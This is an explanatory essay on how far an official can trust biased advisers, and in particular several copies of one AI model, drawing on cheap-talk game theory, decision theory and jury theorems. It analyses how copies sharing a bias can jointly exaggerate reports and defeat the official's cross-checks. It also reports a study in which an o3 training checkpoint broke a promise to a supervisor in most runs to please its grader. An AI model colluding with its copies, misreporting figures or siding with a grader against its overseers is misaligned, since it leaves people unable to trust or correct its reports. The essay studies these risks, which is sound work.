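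In one of Lu's examples, two advisers have different biases, 0.01 and 0.1. The less biased adviser divides the range at 0.01 and 0.51, and the other divides it at 0.06. The four resulting intervals have lengths 0.01, 0.05, 0.45 and 0.49. The more biased adviser's break makes the third interval 0.4 longer than the second. The official's expected loss is 0.017. The less biased adviser alone could divide the range into seven intervals and reduce the loss to 0.0033.

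When several advisers have the same bias, the best outcome the official can get without coordination is the same as with only one of them. As the range of possible states grows relative to the biases, the official's loss rises without limit if the advisers are all biased in the same direction, but levels off near two thirds of the square of their combined biases if there are two advisers biased in opposite directions.

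Two biased advisers can still reveal almost everything, without any penalties, by using a code that Ambrus and Lu devised in 2014 and Lu discusses. Suppose both have a bias of 0.01, and the range is divided into 40 blocks of 40 cells each. The model reports the position of the right cell within its block. The consultant adds the block's number to that position, subtracts 1, and reports the result, starting again from 1 after 40. The official subtracts the model's report from the consultant's to find the block, and so gets within about 0.0003 of the right figure. If either adviser changes its number alone, the official chooses a figure in a different block, at least 0.024 away. That is too far to benefit an adviser who wants to move the decision by 0.01.

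But both advisers have to change their numbers at exactly the same points, which are only about 0.0006 apart. If x lies near one of these points and the two observations fall on opposite sides of it, the official decodes the wrong block. The advisers could also agree to send the numbers for a cell 0.01 higher, and the official could not tell.

### Two budgets and one shared bias

Battaglini's two-issue construction trusts each adviser only along the direction in which its preferences match the official's own.

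If both biases are (2, 1), both advisers can be trusted on the same measure of how spending should be divided between walls and pumps, 2p − w. At w = 10 and p = 6, both will report that this equals 2, so the official gets the same equation twice. The points that satisfy it form a line, which includes (10, 6), (8, 5) and (12, 7), the last of which is the decision both advisers want. Both might lie about which point on the line is the true one, so neither can help the official choose.

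Only the level of spending remains to be settled, and that is the one-adviser game, played along the line with a bias of √5. If the right division between walls and pumps gives no clue to the right level, the model's report alone could have revealed the division, and the consultant's adds nothing. In theory, applying the lowest-report rule to 2w + p would recover the level. But both advisers could report (12, 7), just as both could report 0.583 when there was only one figure to decide.

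### When lying is costly

So far, lying has not in itself made an adviser worse off. Vaccari (2022), in *Efficient Communication in Organizations*, asks what changes if it does, and more so the further the lie is from the truth, as when a manager has to divert staff to fabricate figures. The decision maker in this game chooses between two actions. An arrangement is efficient if it allows an equilibrium in which the decision is always right and nobody lies.

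Suppose an official must decide whether to build a flood barrier. Its net benefit is θ million pounds, and the official wants it built only if θ is zero or more. The model and the consultant each gain 3 if the barrier is built, and each £1 million by which an adviser misstates θ lowers that adviser's payoff by 1. A single adviser would lie whenever θ was just below zero, so the official asks both in private and builds only if they report the same non-negative figure. Neither can then get the barrier built by lying alone, but if θ is −1, both can report 0. Each gains 3 from the barrier and loses 1 for the lie, and would get nothing by telling the truth, because the barrier would not be built. Having them speak publicly, one after the other, does not prevent this, because once the model has said 0, the consultant does best to say the same.

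Now suppose the official also consults the treasury analyst, who gains 3 if the official does *not* build. Asking the model and the analyst in private doesn't work either. Suppose the model reports 0.1 and the analyst reports −0.1. If the official builds after these reports, the model will report 0.1 even when θ is −0.1. If the official doesn't build, the analyst will report −0.1 even when θ is 0.1. The official can't punish both because the only options are to build, which benefits the model, or not to build, which benefits the analyst.

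Having the advisers report publicly, one after the other, solves the problem. The model goes first. If it reports a negative figure, the official doesn't build the barrier. If it reports zero or more, the official builds unless the analyst then reports −3 or less. Suppose θ is 1. To stop the barrier, the analyst would have to misstate θ by 4, a loss of 4 for a gain of 3, so the analyst tells the truth. If θ is instead −1 and the model reports 1, the analyst can stop the barrier by reporting −3, a loss of only 2. The model would then bear the penalty for lying and gain nothing, so it reports honestly. The two can't gain by colluding, because any change in the decision that helps one hurts the other.

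Vaccari proved that this is the only efficient and collusion-proof arrangement among those defined only by whether the advisers are biased in the same direction and whether they speak in private or in public.

The positive half of this result doesn't hold for cheap talk, where advisers lose nothing by lying. The analyst would then report −3 every time, and Vaccari notes that no arrangement is efficient when the decision is between two actions. The uniqueness also depends on there being only two actions. With a range of possible actions, private advice from opposed advisers could also work, though Vaccari says the official would have to commit in advance to carrying out extreme threats.

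The argument against consulting advisers who share a bias also applies to copies of one AI model. Such advisers gain from telling a lie together even when lying has a downside for each of them, and they gain more when it has none. An AI model needs no more effort to write a false figure than a true one, so any downside would have to come from its training or from later checks on its answers.

Adding a source with the opposite bias does not always help the audience when sources lose something by lying. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) studies two news sources with opposed biases that report at the same time. The second source restrains the first but also adds distortions of its own. Under the paper's rule for choosing among the many equilibria, the audience is better off with both sources if the two are symmetric, or if the second source loses enough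 by lying. However, an audience that is sceptical enough can learn almost everything from one source and may be worse off with two.

### The cost of believing the advisers

In the flood-defence example, suppose the model and the consultant both report the share of the fund to spend as x + 1/12. An official who believes them overspends by 1/12 and has an expected loss of about b² = 1/144, or 0.007. (The exact figure is 0.0066, because the official can't spend more than the whole fund.) An official who expects the two to act together, and so plays the one-adviser game with them, has an expected loss of 0.028, about four times that of the official who believes them.

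Believing the advisers amounts to letting them decide. Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) compares asking a better-informed subordinate for advice with handing over the decision. Handing it over is better unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the decision maker's uncertainty.

The arithmetic of the flood-defence example shows why. An adviser who decides uses everything it knows and misses by b each time. An adviser who only advises has to be vague to be believed, and the lost detail costs more than the bias. With N intervals, the expected loss in the one-adviser game is

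1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

When there are two or more intervals, the second term alone is at least b². For small biases, the whole expression is about b/3. Halving the bias therefore halves the loss from asking for advice, while the loss from handing over the decision falls by three quarters.

| Bias b | Loss from believing x + b | Loss in the best one-adviser equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 |
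| 1/40 | 0.0006 | 0.0083 |
| 1/12 | 0.007 | 0.028 |
| 1/4 | 0.063 | 0.083 |
| 1/3 | 0.111 | 0.083 |

The middle column leaves out the limit on total spending. Including the limit would lower the larger figures somewhat. Once b passes about 0.3, the official does better to ignore the advisers and spend half the fund.

This modest loss would be the same without the consultant. A lone model would also report x + 1/12 to an official who believed every report, and the official would make the same decision.

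The official also can't just decide to take the advice at face value, because anyone who knows the bias will be tempted to subtract it. To get the benefit of delegation, the official has to give up the power to adjust the figure. Dessein found that even keeping a veto usually makes the decision maker worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme.

Delegation also makes sense only if the official knows roughly how large the bias is. An official who trusts the two reports because they match may be delegating the decision without realising it. Two advisers with a bias of 1/2 would agree just as closely as two with a bias of 1/12, but believing the more biased pair would give the official a loss of about 0.17, twice the loss from taking no advice.

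## Do copies of one AI model act as many advisers or as one?

Suppose the official replaces the consultant with a second copy of the AI model. Both copies read the same surveys and prompt, and both lean towards spending 1/12 too much. To judge an arrangement with two advisers, economists ask whether either would gain by changing its report while the other's stayed the same. That test made sense with the consultant, who could decide to say something different from the model. But the same weights produce both copies' reports. The weights act as a policy, a rule that fixes how likely each answer is in each situation, so changing the policy changes what every copy says.

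### One policy, one message

Suppose the copies do not randomise, so the same prompt always yields the same answer. If the policy reports m when the right share is x, all n copies report m. The official may plan a response to every combination of reports, but only unanimous ones ever occur. Let a(m) be what the official spends when all the copies report m.

A policy that serves the model's objective will report, in each state, the m for which a(m) is closest to x + 1/12. The official, who knows the policy, will set a(m) to the average of the states in which the policy reports m. These two conditions also define an equilibrium with a single adviser, so the possible outcomes are the same. With two copies or a hundred, the policy can credibly convey only whether x is above or below 1/3, and the official's expected loss is at least 0.028.

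The official's plan for handling disagreement has no effect on copies. The lowest-report rule worked on separate advisers because one adviser's honest report put a ceiling on the decision. With copies, both reports change together. At x = 0.50, the decision is 0.50 if the policy makes both copies report 0.50, and 0.583 if it makes both report 0.583. Separate advisers would have to deviate jointly to reach 0.583, but copies need only a change to their shared policy.

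Numbering the copies in their prompts lets them send different messages, but it doesn't help the official, because one rule still determines both messages from the state. The pair is in effect one longer message, and the limit on a single adviser holds for messages of any length.

### When the copies randomise

Copies usually randomise, so their reports can differ even when they get the same prompt. The policy then determines how likely each answer is, but not which combination of answers the copies give.

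Suppose each copy's report is either 0.05 above or 0.05 below a central figure, with equal probability, and the official spends the lower of two reports. At least one report will be low three times in four, so the decision is on average 0.025 below the central figure. A policy with a target of x + 1/12 will compensate with a central figure 0.025 higher, so the average decision will again be x + 1/12, with the same bias as before and some added scatter.

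Random draws also undermine honest reporting under the economists' test. When two advisers reported exactly, neither could raise the decision alone. Now suppose both copies centre their reports on the truth, and one of them raises its central figure by 0.01. In the one case in four where only that copy's report lands low, the decision rises by 0.01, the direction its bias favours. In the other cases the decision stays the same. So even a copy that could change its report alone would gain by exaggerating.

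Asking many copies does let the official see how often each answer comes up. If each copy says "high" with probability x, a single answer reveals little about x, but the share of "high" answers among 1,000 copies will usually be within about 0.03 of it. However, this share now serves as the message, and if the official takes it at face value, a biased policy will exaggerate by saying "high" with probability x + 1/12. Asking more copies gives the official a more precise estimate of that probability but doesn't remove the exaggeration.

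### One player who forgets

Game theorists study a similar situation called imperfect recall, in which a player forgets things it once knew or did. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) suggests treating many runs of the same source code as a single agent whose runs lack one another's information. On this view, an official who asks a hundred fresh copies the same question is consulting one player who forgets each time that it has already answered.

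The standard example is Piccione and Rubinstein's absent-minded driver, who comes to two motorway exits that look the same and can't remember at either whether it is the first. Taking the first exit is worth 0, taking the second is worth 4, and missing both is worth 1. Always exiting yields 0 and never exiting yields 1, but continuing with probability 2/3 at each exit yields 4/3 on average. Someone with a perfect memory who decides alone never has to randomise to do as well as possible, but a forgetful player sometimes does, and so might a policy that runs in many copies.

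What the player forgets also matters. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) distinguishes forgetful agents, which have a separate rule for each decision, from absent-minded ones, which apply one shared rule because they can't tell whether they have already decided. Numbered copies are more like forgetful agents, and copies with identical prompts are more like absent-minded ones. Against an opponent, either kind of memory loss can leave a game without any equilibrium in which the agent randomises separately at each decision. The official's game always has an equilibrium, since the official can ignore every message, but results about ordinary players still may not carry over to copies.

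Tewolde and colleagues compare two tests of a forgetful player's plan. A plan passes the first if the player wouldn't gain by acting differently only on the current occasion. It passes the second if the player wouldn't gain by acting differently on every occasion it can't tell apart from the current one. The best overall plan passes both tests, but other plans can pass one and fail the other. Under the lowest-report rule, with copies that don't randomise, honesty passes the first test, where only one answer changes, but fails the second, where all the answers change together.

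The right test depends on how the copies reach their answers. They may simply do what they were trained to do, treat the other copies' answers as fixed when they reason, or expect the other copies to reason just as they do.

### A policy fixed by training

Copies of an AI model answering a question about flood defences may not reason about the official or each other. They follow a policy set during training. If training never involved the official's way of reading reports, the policy won't adjust to it, and the official may be able to measure the bias and subtract it. For this purpose, asking a hundred copies instead of one only reduces sampling noise.

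It then matters which behaviour training rewarded. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model sides with its grader, the automated process that scores its answers during training. They made two versions of the same model by training each on a different set of thousands of invented documents. In one set, the grader preferred one thing and the developer's leadership preferred the opposite. In the other set, these preferences were reversed. If the model acts on what it believes the grader prefers, the two versions should behave differently.

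The researchers applied this method to four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run used rewards to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. They began with trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model leaned further towards the grader as training went on. When the documents instead described conflicts among users, leadership and EU law, the model's behaviour changed comparatively little between stages.

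In a more serious follow-up test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. Each condition had about 300 runs.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task done | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Each of these runs used a copy of the model. If the official asked a hundred copies of the late version that believed the grader wanted the task done, about 87 would break the promise and 13 would keep it, so a majority vote would almost always favor breaking it. Random sampling made some copies behave differently, but every copy had the same tendency to do what it believed the grader wanted, because that tendency was in the weights.

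The method worked well on models that the researchers had deliberately trained to please the grader, the leadership or users, but on three of four evaluations the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The growth during o3's training was uneven, with mixed results on two of the evaluations. The versions tested had no safety training, so the percentages are not estimates for released models. Still, the results show that training on reward can give all copies the same unintended bias, and that this bias can grow stronger as training continues.

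### Copies that take the others' answers as given

Suppose instead that each copy works out its best report while treating the other copies' reports as fixed. The economists' test then describes how the copies behave. At x = 0.50, any common figure up to 0.583 is an equilibrium under the lowest-report rule, so separate advisers might fail to settle on the one that suits them best. Are copies any better at finding the same answer without talking?

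In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking 16 AI models and 301 people 12 open questions, such as "name any city in the world". Some participants only had to give a valid answer, some would get a reward for matching a partner's answer, and some would get a reward for giving a different answer from their partner. They asked each model each question 50 times under each instruction, in separate calls. The table shows how often two people, or two copies of the same model, gave the same answer.

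| Instruction | People | Copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% |
| Match your partner | 31% | 72% |
| Differ from your partner | 4% | 27% |

Copies matched far more often than people in every condition. They matched 58% of the time without any incentive to do so, and adding one raised this by only 14 percentage points. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy raised agreement by only 1.7 points when matching was rewarded and lowered it by 2 points when differing was rewarded. The copies seem to have matched mainly because they were alike, rather than by reasoning about their similarity.

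Differing was harder for the copies, even though they could produce alternatives. When told to write a long list of valid answers and then pick one at random, copies agreed only 12% of the time. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, also reduced agreement under all three instructions. Even at the highest temperatures, copies still matched more often than people did.

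*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker ability to coordinate. Each model answered 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, 90 times per question, with the options in three different orders. The models' answers matched more often than people's when the instruction was just to pick an answer. That lead narrowed when the instruction was to coordinate, and people clearly did better on the Nottingham questions. More reasoning didn't help. One model often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose whichever option was listed first.

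Copies can match by choosing the first option if they all see the same list, so an official might disrupt some tacit coordination by ordering the material differently in each prompt. But that wouldn't help much with the flood-defence fund, because under the lowest-report rule, exaggerating by exactly 1/12 is never worse for an adviser, whatever the others report. Each copy can arrive at x + 1/12 without guessing what the others will do.

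### Copies that expect the others to reason as they do

The official might try to set the copies against each other by rewarding whichever one exposes the other's exaggeration. Suppose each copy's payoff is 3 if both stand by the exaggerated figure and 1 if both expose it. If only one exposes it, that copy gets 4 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which standing by the figure means cooperating and exposing it means defecting, so the official wants the copies to defect.

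Each copy gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. But if the copies are sure to make the same choice, the only possible results are 3 each and 1 each, which seems to favour cooperating. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, trace this conflict to two theories of rational choice. Under causal decision theory, a player should consider only what its choice causes, and one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. Under evidential decision theory, a player should choose the action that would be the best news about the outcome, and choosing to cooperate is good news because it indicates that the other copy will cooperate too.

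In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, the philosopher David Lewis (1979) showed that the dispute was already present in another puzzle, Newcomb's problem. A player can take a thousand dollars or leave it, and will receive a million if a predictor has foreseen that the player will leave the thousand. Lewis pointed out that the ideal way to predict someone is to build a replica of that person, place it in the same situation and watch what it does. The other prisoner can serve as that replica, and it needn't be a very good one. If p is the chance that the two choose alike, then on the evidential view leaving the thousand is worth 1,000,000p and taking it is worth 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − p), so leaving it is better once p exceeds 50.05%.

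Lewis nevertheless sided with the causal view. Leslie (1991) took the other side. He imagined a universe whose two halves contain exact doubles, so that someone who throws a stone at a bird in one half can be certain that their double will throw one too. Leslie called this "quasi-causing" and thought it just as good as real causation for making sure that something gets done.

People rarely deal with exact copies of themselves, but copying software is normal, as Conitzer and Oesterheld note. The official needs to know which decision theory the copies follow, but not which theory is right. Copies that reason causally would expose each other, while copies that reason evidentially would cooperate with each other, even if they couldn't communicate.

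Copies can also be treated as something between many advisers and one. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) defines an equilibrium for players who are only partly alike. A player who considers changing its strategy expects each of the others to make the same change with probability s, and otherwise to keep its current strategy. When s is 0, this is the ordinary test, which considers a change by one adviser at a time. When s is 1, as for exact copies, the players must choose the common strategy that is best for them all.

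Honest reporting under the lowest-report rule fails this test for any s above zero, because even a slight expectation that both copies will act alike makes exaggeration attractive. At x = 0.50, a copy that switches from 0.50 to 0.583 loses nothing if the other copy stays at 0.50, and gets exactly the outcome its bias favors if the other switches too.

Kundu and colleagues also tested how nine AI models responded to being told that another player's decision-making was similar to theirs. Each model played a one-round prisoner's dilemma ten times at each stated level of similarity, from 0% to 100%. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time. Six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini never cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most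 at 80% similarity, in seven of ten runs, and never cooperated above that level.

In their written reasoning, the models mostly referred to their own payoff and not to the common good, so they seem to have cooperated because they expected to benefit. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 were easily misled, and cooperated even when told that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses. Cooperation was also much harder to achieve with more than two players, which matters to an official who asks a hundred copies.

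More capable models may be more inclined to cooperate with copies. Kundu and colleagues cite evaluations by Anthropic in which more capable models had more favourable attitudes towards evidential decision theory. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect cooperation from agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent can treat its own next action as evidence about what similar agents, such as other runs of the same base model, will do. A follow-up, *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), reports that AI agents that planned optimally settled consistently on cooperation in simple social dilemmas.

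But an official can't assume that one model's behaviour will carry over to the next. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play 38 games against one another, copies of themselves and fixed strategies. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating can bring later gains, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. The model's developer was the best predictor of its cooperation rate. Among OpenAI's small models, though, the rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Copies of one model share its disposition, so an update can change it for all of them at once.

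### The case for counting copies separately

Copies can reasonably be seen as partly separate players, since each has its own context and random draws and can't see what the others are writing. A single adviser writing two messages would always succeed in making them match or differ. In the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, two copies failed to match 28% of the time even when matching was rewarded, and they differed only 73% of the time when differing was rewarded.

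Copies can also have different information. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) notes that one copy may not know what another has just learned. Suppose one copy reads only the river surveys and another reads only the repair reports. A single adviser who had read both could use all of that information in both messages, but each copy can use only what it has read. The argument that two messages amount to one longer message therefore no longer holds exactly.

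Because the copies report separately, the official could have some leverage over them. Suppose the official threatens to spend nothing on flood defences if two reports differ at all. At x = 0.50, an honest copy has a loss of about 0.007. If it reports 0.583 and the other copy doesn't, spending falls to zero and its loss is 0.34. Exaggerating is worthwhile only if the other copy has a more than 98% chance of making the same change. If honest copies reliably agreed, copies that match as unreliably as those in the study by Ballestero and colleagues would do better to stay honest.

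But the randomness that makes a joint lie risky also makes honest copies disagree. When they disagree, the official spends nothing and has a loss of x², which averages 1/3 over the whole range. If honest copies disagreed one time in ten, the official's expected loss would be about 0.033, worse than the 0.028 from consulting a single copy.

Treating the copies as fully separate players doesn't help the official much either. They would still share the same bias, as the model and the consultant do, and honest reporting would still be easy to disrupt. Random sampling can change a copy's answer without changing its bias. Changing the prompt is more promising because it can alter the bias, as it did in So and Imas's experiments.

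## How much should agreement among copies raise confidence?

Now suppose the AI model has the same goal as the official and no separate stake in the decision, so every copy reports its honest best estimate of the right share of the flood-defence fund. The copies can still be wrong. How much safer it is to rely on a hundred estimates than on one depends on how many of their mistakes the copies share.

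### What a hundred estimates are worth

Suppose a single copy's errors average zero over many towns' funds and have a standard deviation σ of 0.10. Part of each error is shared by all the copies, like the error from the outdated flood map, and the rest comes from that copy's random draws. Let r be the fraction of the variance σ² (the average squared error) that comes from the shared part. Then r is also the correlation between the errors of any two copies.

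Averaging n answers leaves the shared error untouched but divides the variance of the individual errors by n, because they are independent. The variance of the average is therefore

rσ² + (1 − r)σ²/n = σ²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n.

If the errors were independent, r would be 0 and the variance would be σ²/n. The effective number of answers is how many independent answers would give an average with the same variance as the correlated ones:

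n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

As n grows, this number approaches but never exceeds 1/r. The formula goes back to *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), where Clemen and Winkler noted that this limit tends to be low.

| Correlation r | Ten answers are worth | A hundred answers are worth | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
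| 0.8 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

With r = 0.5, ten copies reduce the standard deviation of the official's error from 0.10 to 0.074. Ninety more copies reduce it to 0.071, which is about as low as it can go. A hundred independent answers would reduce it to 0.01.

The official can't work out r from the answers to one question. In this example, the hundred answers have a standard deviation of about 0.07. The usual margin of error is that figure divided by √100, or 0.007. The true margin of error is ten times larger, because the shared error moves all the answers together without adding to their scatter. To estimate r, the official has to ask many questions with known answers and check whether the copies err in the same direction on the same questions.

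The effective number is measured in single answers from the same model, so it can rise just because each answer has become less informative. Suppose the official raises the temperature, and this doubles the variance of each answer by adding only individual noise. The correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so the ceiling on the effective number rises from two answers to four. But each answer is now half as informative, and the average of a great many copies is only as good as before.

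Human experts' forecasts are correlated too. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* cites a study in which 13 managers and sales staff forecast how many pages *Time* magazine would sell each year. The average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60, so by the formula the 13 forecasters were worth about 1.6 independent ones. Other studies the paper cites found correlations between 0.76 and 0.97 in medicine, economic modelling and sports forecasting. These are correlations between forecasts, not errors, so some of the agreement comes from experts being right together.

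In Broomell and Budescu's model, experts agree more when their evidence overlaps and they give each piece similar importance, and less when their judgements are noisy. Two copies with the same prompt see the same evidence and tend to judge it the same way. The formula for the correlation between their judgements then reduces to 1/(1 + δ), where δ is the ratio of noise to signal, so only random sampling keeps the copies from agreeing perfectly.

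### A constant error

So far the shared error has averaged zero over many questions. Now suppose every copy also adds a constant b to its estimate, and the official doesn't know b. As with a known bias, the average of many copies approaches x + b.

Any set of reports is equally probable whether x is 0.50 and b is 0.10, or x is 0.55 and b is 0.05, so no number of reports can show which is true. Asking more copies gives a more precise estimate of x + b, but it doesn't help separate x from b.

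For example, suppose the official thinks b is equally likely to be 0 or 0.15, and has no idea what x is. A million copies give an average of 0.60. The right share is then either 0.60 or 0.45, and the two are still equally likely. The official can learn something about b from polling only when the average is near the edges of the range. An average of 1.04 would show that b is at least 0.04, because the right share can't exceed 1.

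Under the law of large numbers, the average of many independent estimates converges on the truth, but only if each estimate is right on average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls this condition both essential and suspicious. It notes that the result would still hold under much weaker assumptions about independence, but not without this condition.

Testing the model on questions with known answers can still reveal b if b is the same for every question. Knowing only the average correct answer can be enough. If the official knows that the right shares for 200 similar towns average 0.50, and the model's reports for those towns average 0.58, then b is about 0.08.

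### Majority votes

When a question has only two possible answers, such as whether an embankment will survive the winter, the official can take a majority vote among the copies.

The classic argument that agreement should raise confidence comes from a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose each voter is right with the same probability, above one half, and the voters' mistakes are independent. Then the majority becomes more likely to be right as the number of voters grows, and the probability approaches 1. If each of 25 voters is right 69% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

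Copies can't see one another's answers, so they don't influence one another's votes. But this doesn't make their votes statistically independent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Voters who never meet may still rely on the same evidence, concepts and methods. One voter's error makes it more likely that something they share is misleading, and so that the others are wrong too.

Suppose 70% of the official's questions are easy for the AI model and 30% are hard. Each copy has a 90% chance of being right on an easy question but only a 20% chance on a hard one, perhaps because the model learned a plausible but false rule about clay embankments. Overall, a copy is right 69% of the time. The official can't tell which questions are hard.

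| Votes | Theorem's prediction at 69% | Majority right, easy questions | Majority right, hard questions | Majority right, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 90% | 20% | 69.0% |
| 3 | 77% | 97% | 10% | 71.2% |
| 5 | 82% | 99% | 6% | 71.1% |
| 9 | 89% | 99.9% | 2% | 70.5% |
| 25 | 98% | 100% | 0.04% | 70.0% |

A majority vote of 25 copies is only one percentage point more accurate than a single copy, although the theorem predicted a gain of 29 points. On the hard questions, the wrong copies outvote the few that are right, so the majority is almost always wrong. Accuracy in this example is highest with three votes. Beyond that, the losses on hard questions outweigh the gains on easy ones.

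Krishna Ladha extended Condorcet's theorem to dependent voters in 1992, showing that the majority of a very large group still approaches certainty of being correct if the average correlation between voters is small enough. In the example above, the correlation between two copies' votes stays at 0.48 however many copies the official adds. Kaniovski (2008) studied a different pattern of dependence, in which enlarging a positively correlated jury can make it less accurate up to a certain size and more accurate after that. So the correlation alone doesn't determine whether more votes help.

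*A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2002) describes a situation closer to that of copies. In one example, the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime, and every juror finds this evidence convincing. In the model, the jurors share one body of evidence, and their votes depend on the truth only through that evidence. Each juror is more likely than not to interpret it as an ideal observer would. As the jury grows, the chance that its majority matches the ideal interpretation approaches certainty, but the chance that the majority is correct approaches only the chance that the evidence isn't misleading.

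Agreement among copies should raise confidence less than agreement among jurors who have all read the same evidence. Jurors may misinterpret the evidence in different ways, and in a large jury those mistakes cancel out. Copies share both the evidence and the weights that interpret it. If the model tends to misread a certain kind of survey, the majority of copies will converge on that misreading, even when an ideal observer would have reached the truth from the same evidence.

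A more general theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia covers this case by treating everything the voters share as part of the circumstances of the vote. As the group grows, the chance that the majority is right approaches the chance that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the chance that they favour neither side. For copies of a model, the circumstances are the question, the prompt and the weights. The majority's accuracy therefore approaches the share of questions on which the model is right more often than not, which is 70% in the example.

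The theorem also guarantees that larger groups do better if, for every distance d, a voter's accuracy is exactly d above one half at least as often as it is exactly d below. The model in the example doesn't meet this condition, because its accuracy is 0.3 below one half on 30% of questions and never exactly 0.3 above. This is why the group's accuracy could fall after the third vote.

In *Independent opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) distinguish four kinds of independence and argue that the right one depends on factors such as what evidence people share. Once the question and the prompt are fixed, copies are independent in a very strict sense, because only their separate random draws differ. People are rarely this independent. But this independence makes a majority reliable only on questions where each copy is more likely right than wrong, and the official doesn't know which questions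 those are.

When there are more than two possible answers, the most common answer in a large poll can be right even if each copy is right less than half the time. If each copy has a 40% chance of being right and the mistakes are scattered among many wrong answers, the right answer will be the most common. But if 45% of the copies make the same mistake, that mistake will be the most common answer. In general, a large poll shows which answer the model is most likely to give to the prompt, and the official still has to judge how far to trust that answer.

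### When ten copies agree

Suppose the official thinks "yes" and "no" are equally likely and asks a source that is right 70% of the time, whichever answer is correct. After one "yes", the odds in favour of "yes" are 7 to 3. Each further independent "yes" multiplies the odds by 7/3, so ten in total give odds of (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1.

If all ten answers come from one shared judgement, the last nine are certain to match the first, so they add no evidence and the odds stay at 7 to 3. An official who treated the ten as independent would expect to be wrong in about one in 4,800 such cases, but would actually be wrong in three out of ten.

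Even a slight suspicion of a common source should greatly reduce the official's confidence in a unanimous answer. Suppose each answer has a 70% chance of being right, and the official is 99% sure that the ten answers are independent but sees a 1% chance that they all repeat a single answer. If all ten match, the odds that they are right are only about 12 to 1. Ten independent answers would all be right less than 3% of the time, so unanimity is evidence of a common source, and the official should raise the chance of one from 1% to about 26%.

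Real copies fall between these extremes. How much their agreement should raise confidence depends mostly on how they behave on the questions they tend to get wrong. The table below uses the model from the voting example, which is 90% accurate on the 70% of questions that are easy, and varies its accuracy on the hard ones.

| Chance of being right on a hard question | Odds that one answer is right | Odds that ten agreeing answers are right |
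|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5 to 1 | 830 to 1 |
| 20% | 2.2 to 1 | 7.6 to 1 |
| 10% | 1.9 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |

If a model merely guesses on hard questions, it will almost never give the same answer to one ten times in a row, so ten matching answers show that the question is almost certainly easy. But if a model is right only 10% of the time on hard questions and gives the same wrong answer the other 90%, it is exactly as consistent when it is wrong as when it is right. In that case agreement doesn't help tell easy questions from hard ones, and even a thousand matching answers would leave the odds that the question is easy at 2.3 to 1.

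So agreement among copies should raise the official's confidence only to the extent that the model's answers vary more when it is wrong. The official can measure this on past questions by recording how often the copies agreed and how often the agreed answer was right. The overall accuracy of single answers isn't enough to calculate how much agreement should raise confidence. In the middle row, treating the copies as independent sources with 69% accuracy would give odds of about 3,000 to 1 instead of 7.6 to 1.

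Agreement is an uncertain guide with human experts too. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) examined expert panels whose forecasts could be checked against outcomes, and found that agreement among the experts did not predict how well a panel performed.

### How people treat repeated reports

People often count a shared source more than once, even when they know it is shared. For *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) paid participants in Bonn to estimate how many items were in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, each produced an estimate that was noisy but right on average. One group saw all four estimates, while the other saw A's estimate and then the averages of A and B, A and C, and A and D. Both groups knew how the numbers were produced and had to pass a quiz on this before starting.

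In one task, the four computers' numbers were 2,543, 10,780, 6,898 and 8,708, and the best estimate was their average, 7,232. The second group saw computer A's number, 2,543, along with 6,662, 4,721 and 5,626, which were each the average of A's number and one of the others. Because they could see A's number, they could recover the other three with simple arithmetic. Averaging the four messages would have given 4,888, because A's low number is in all of them. The median estimate was 7,232 in the first group and 6,200 in the second.

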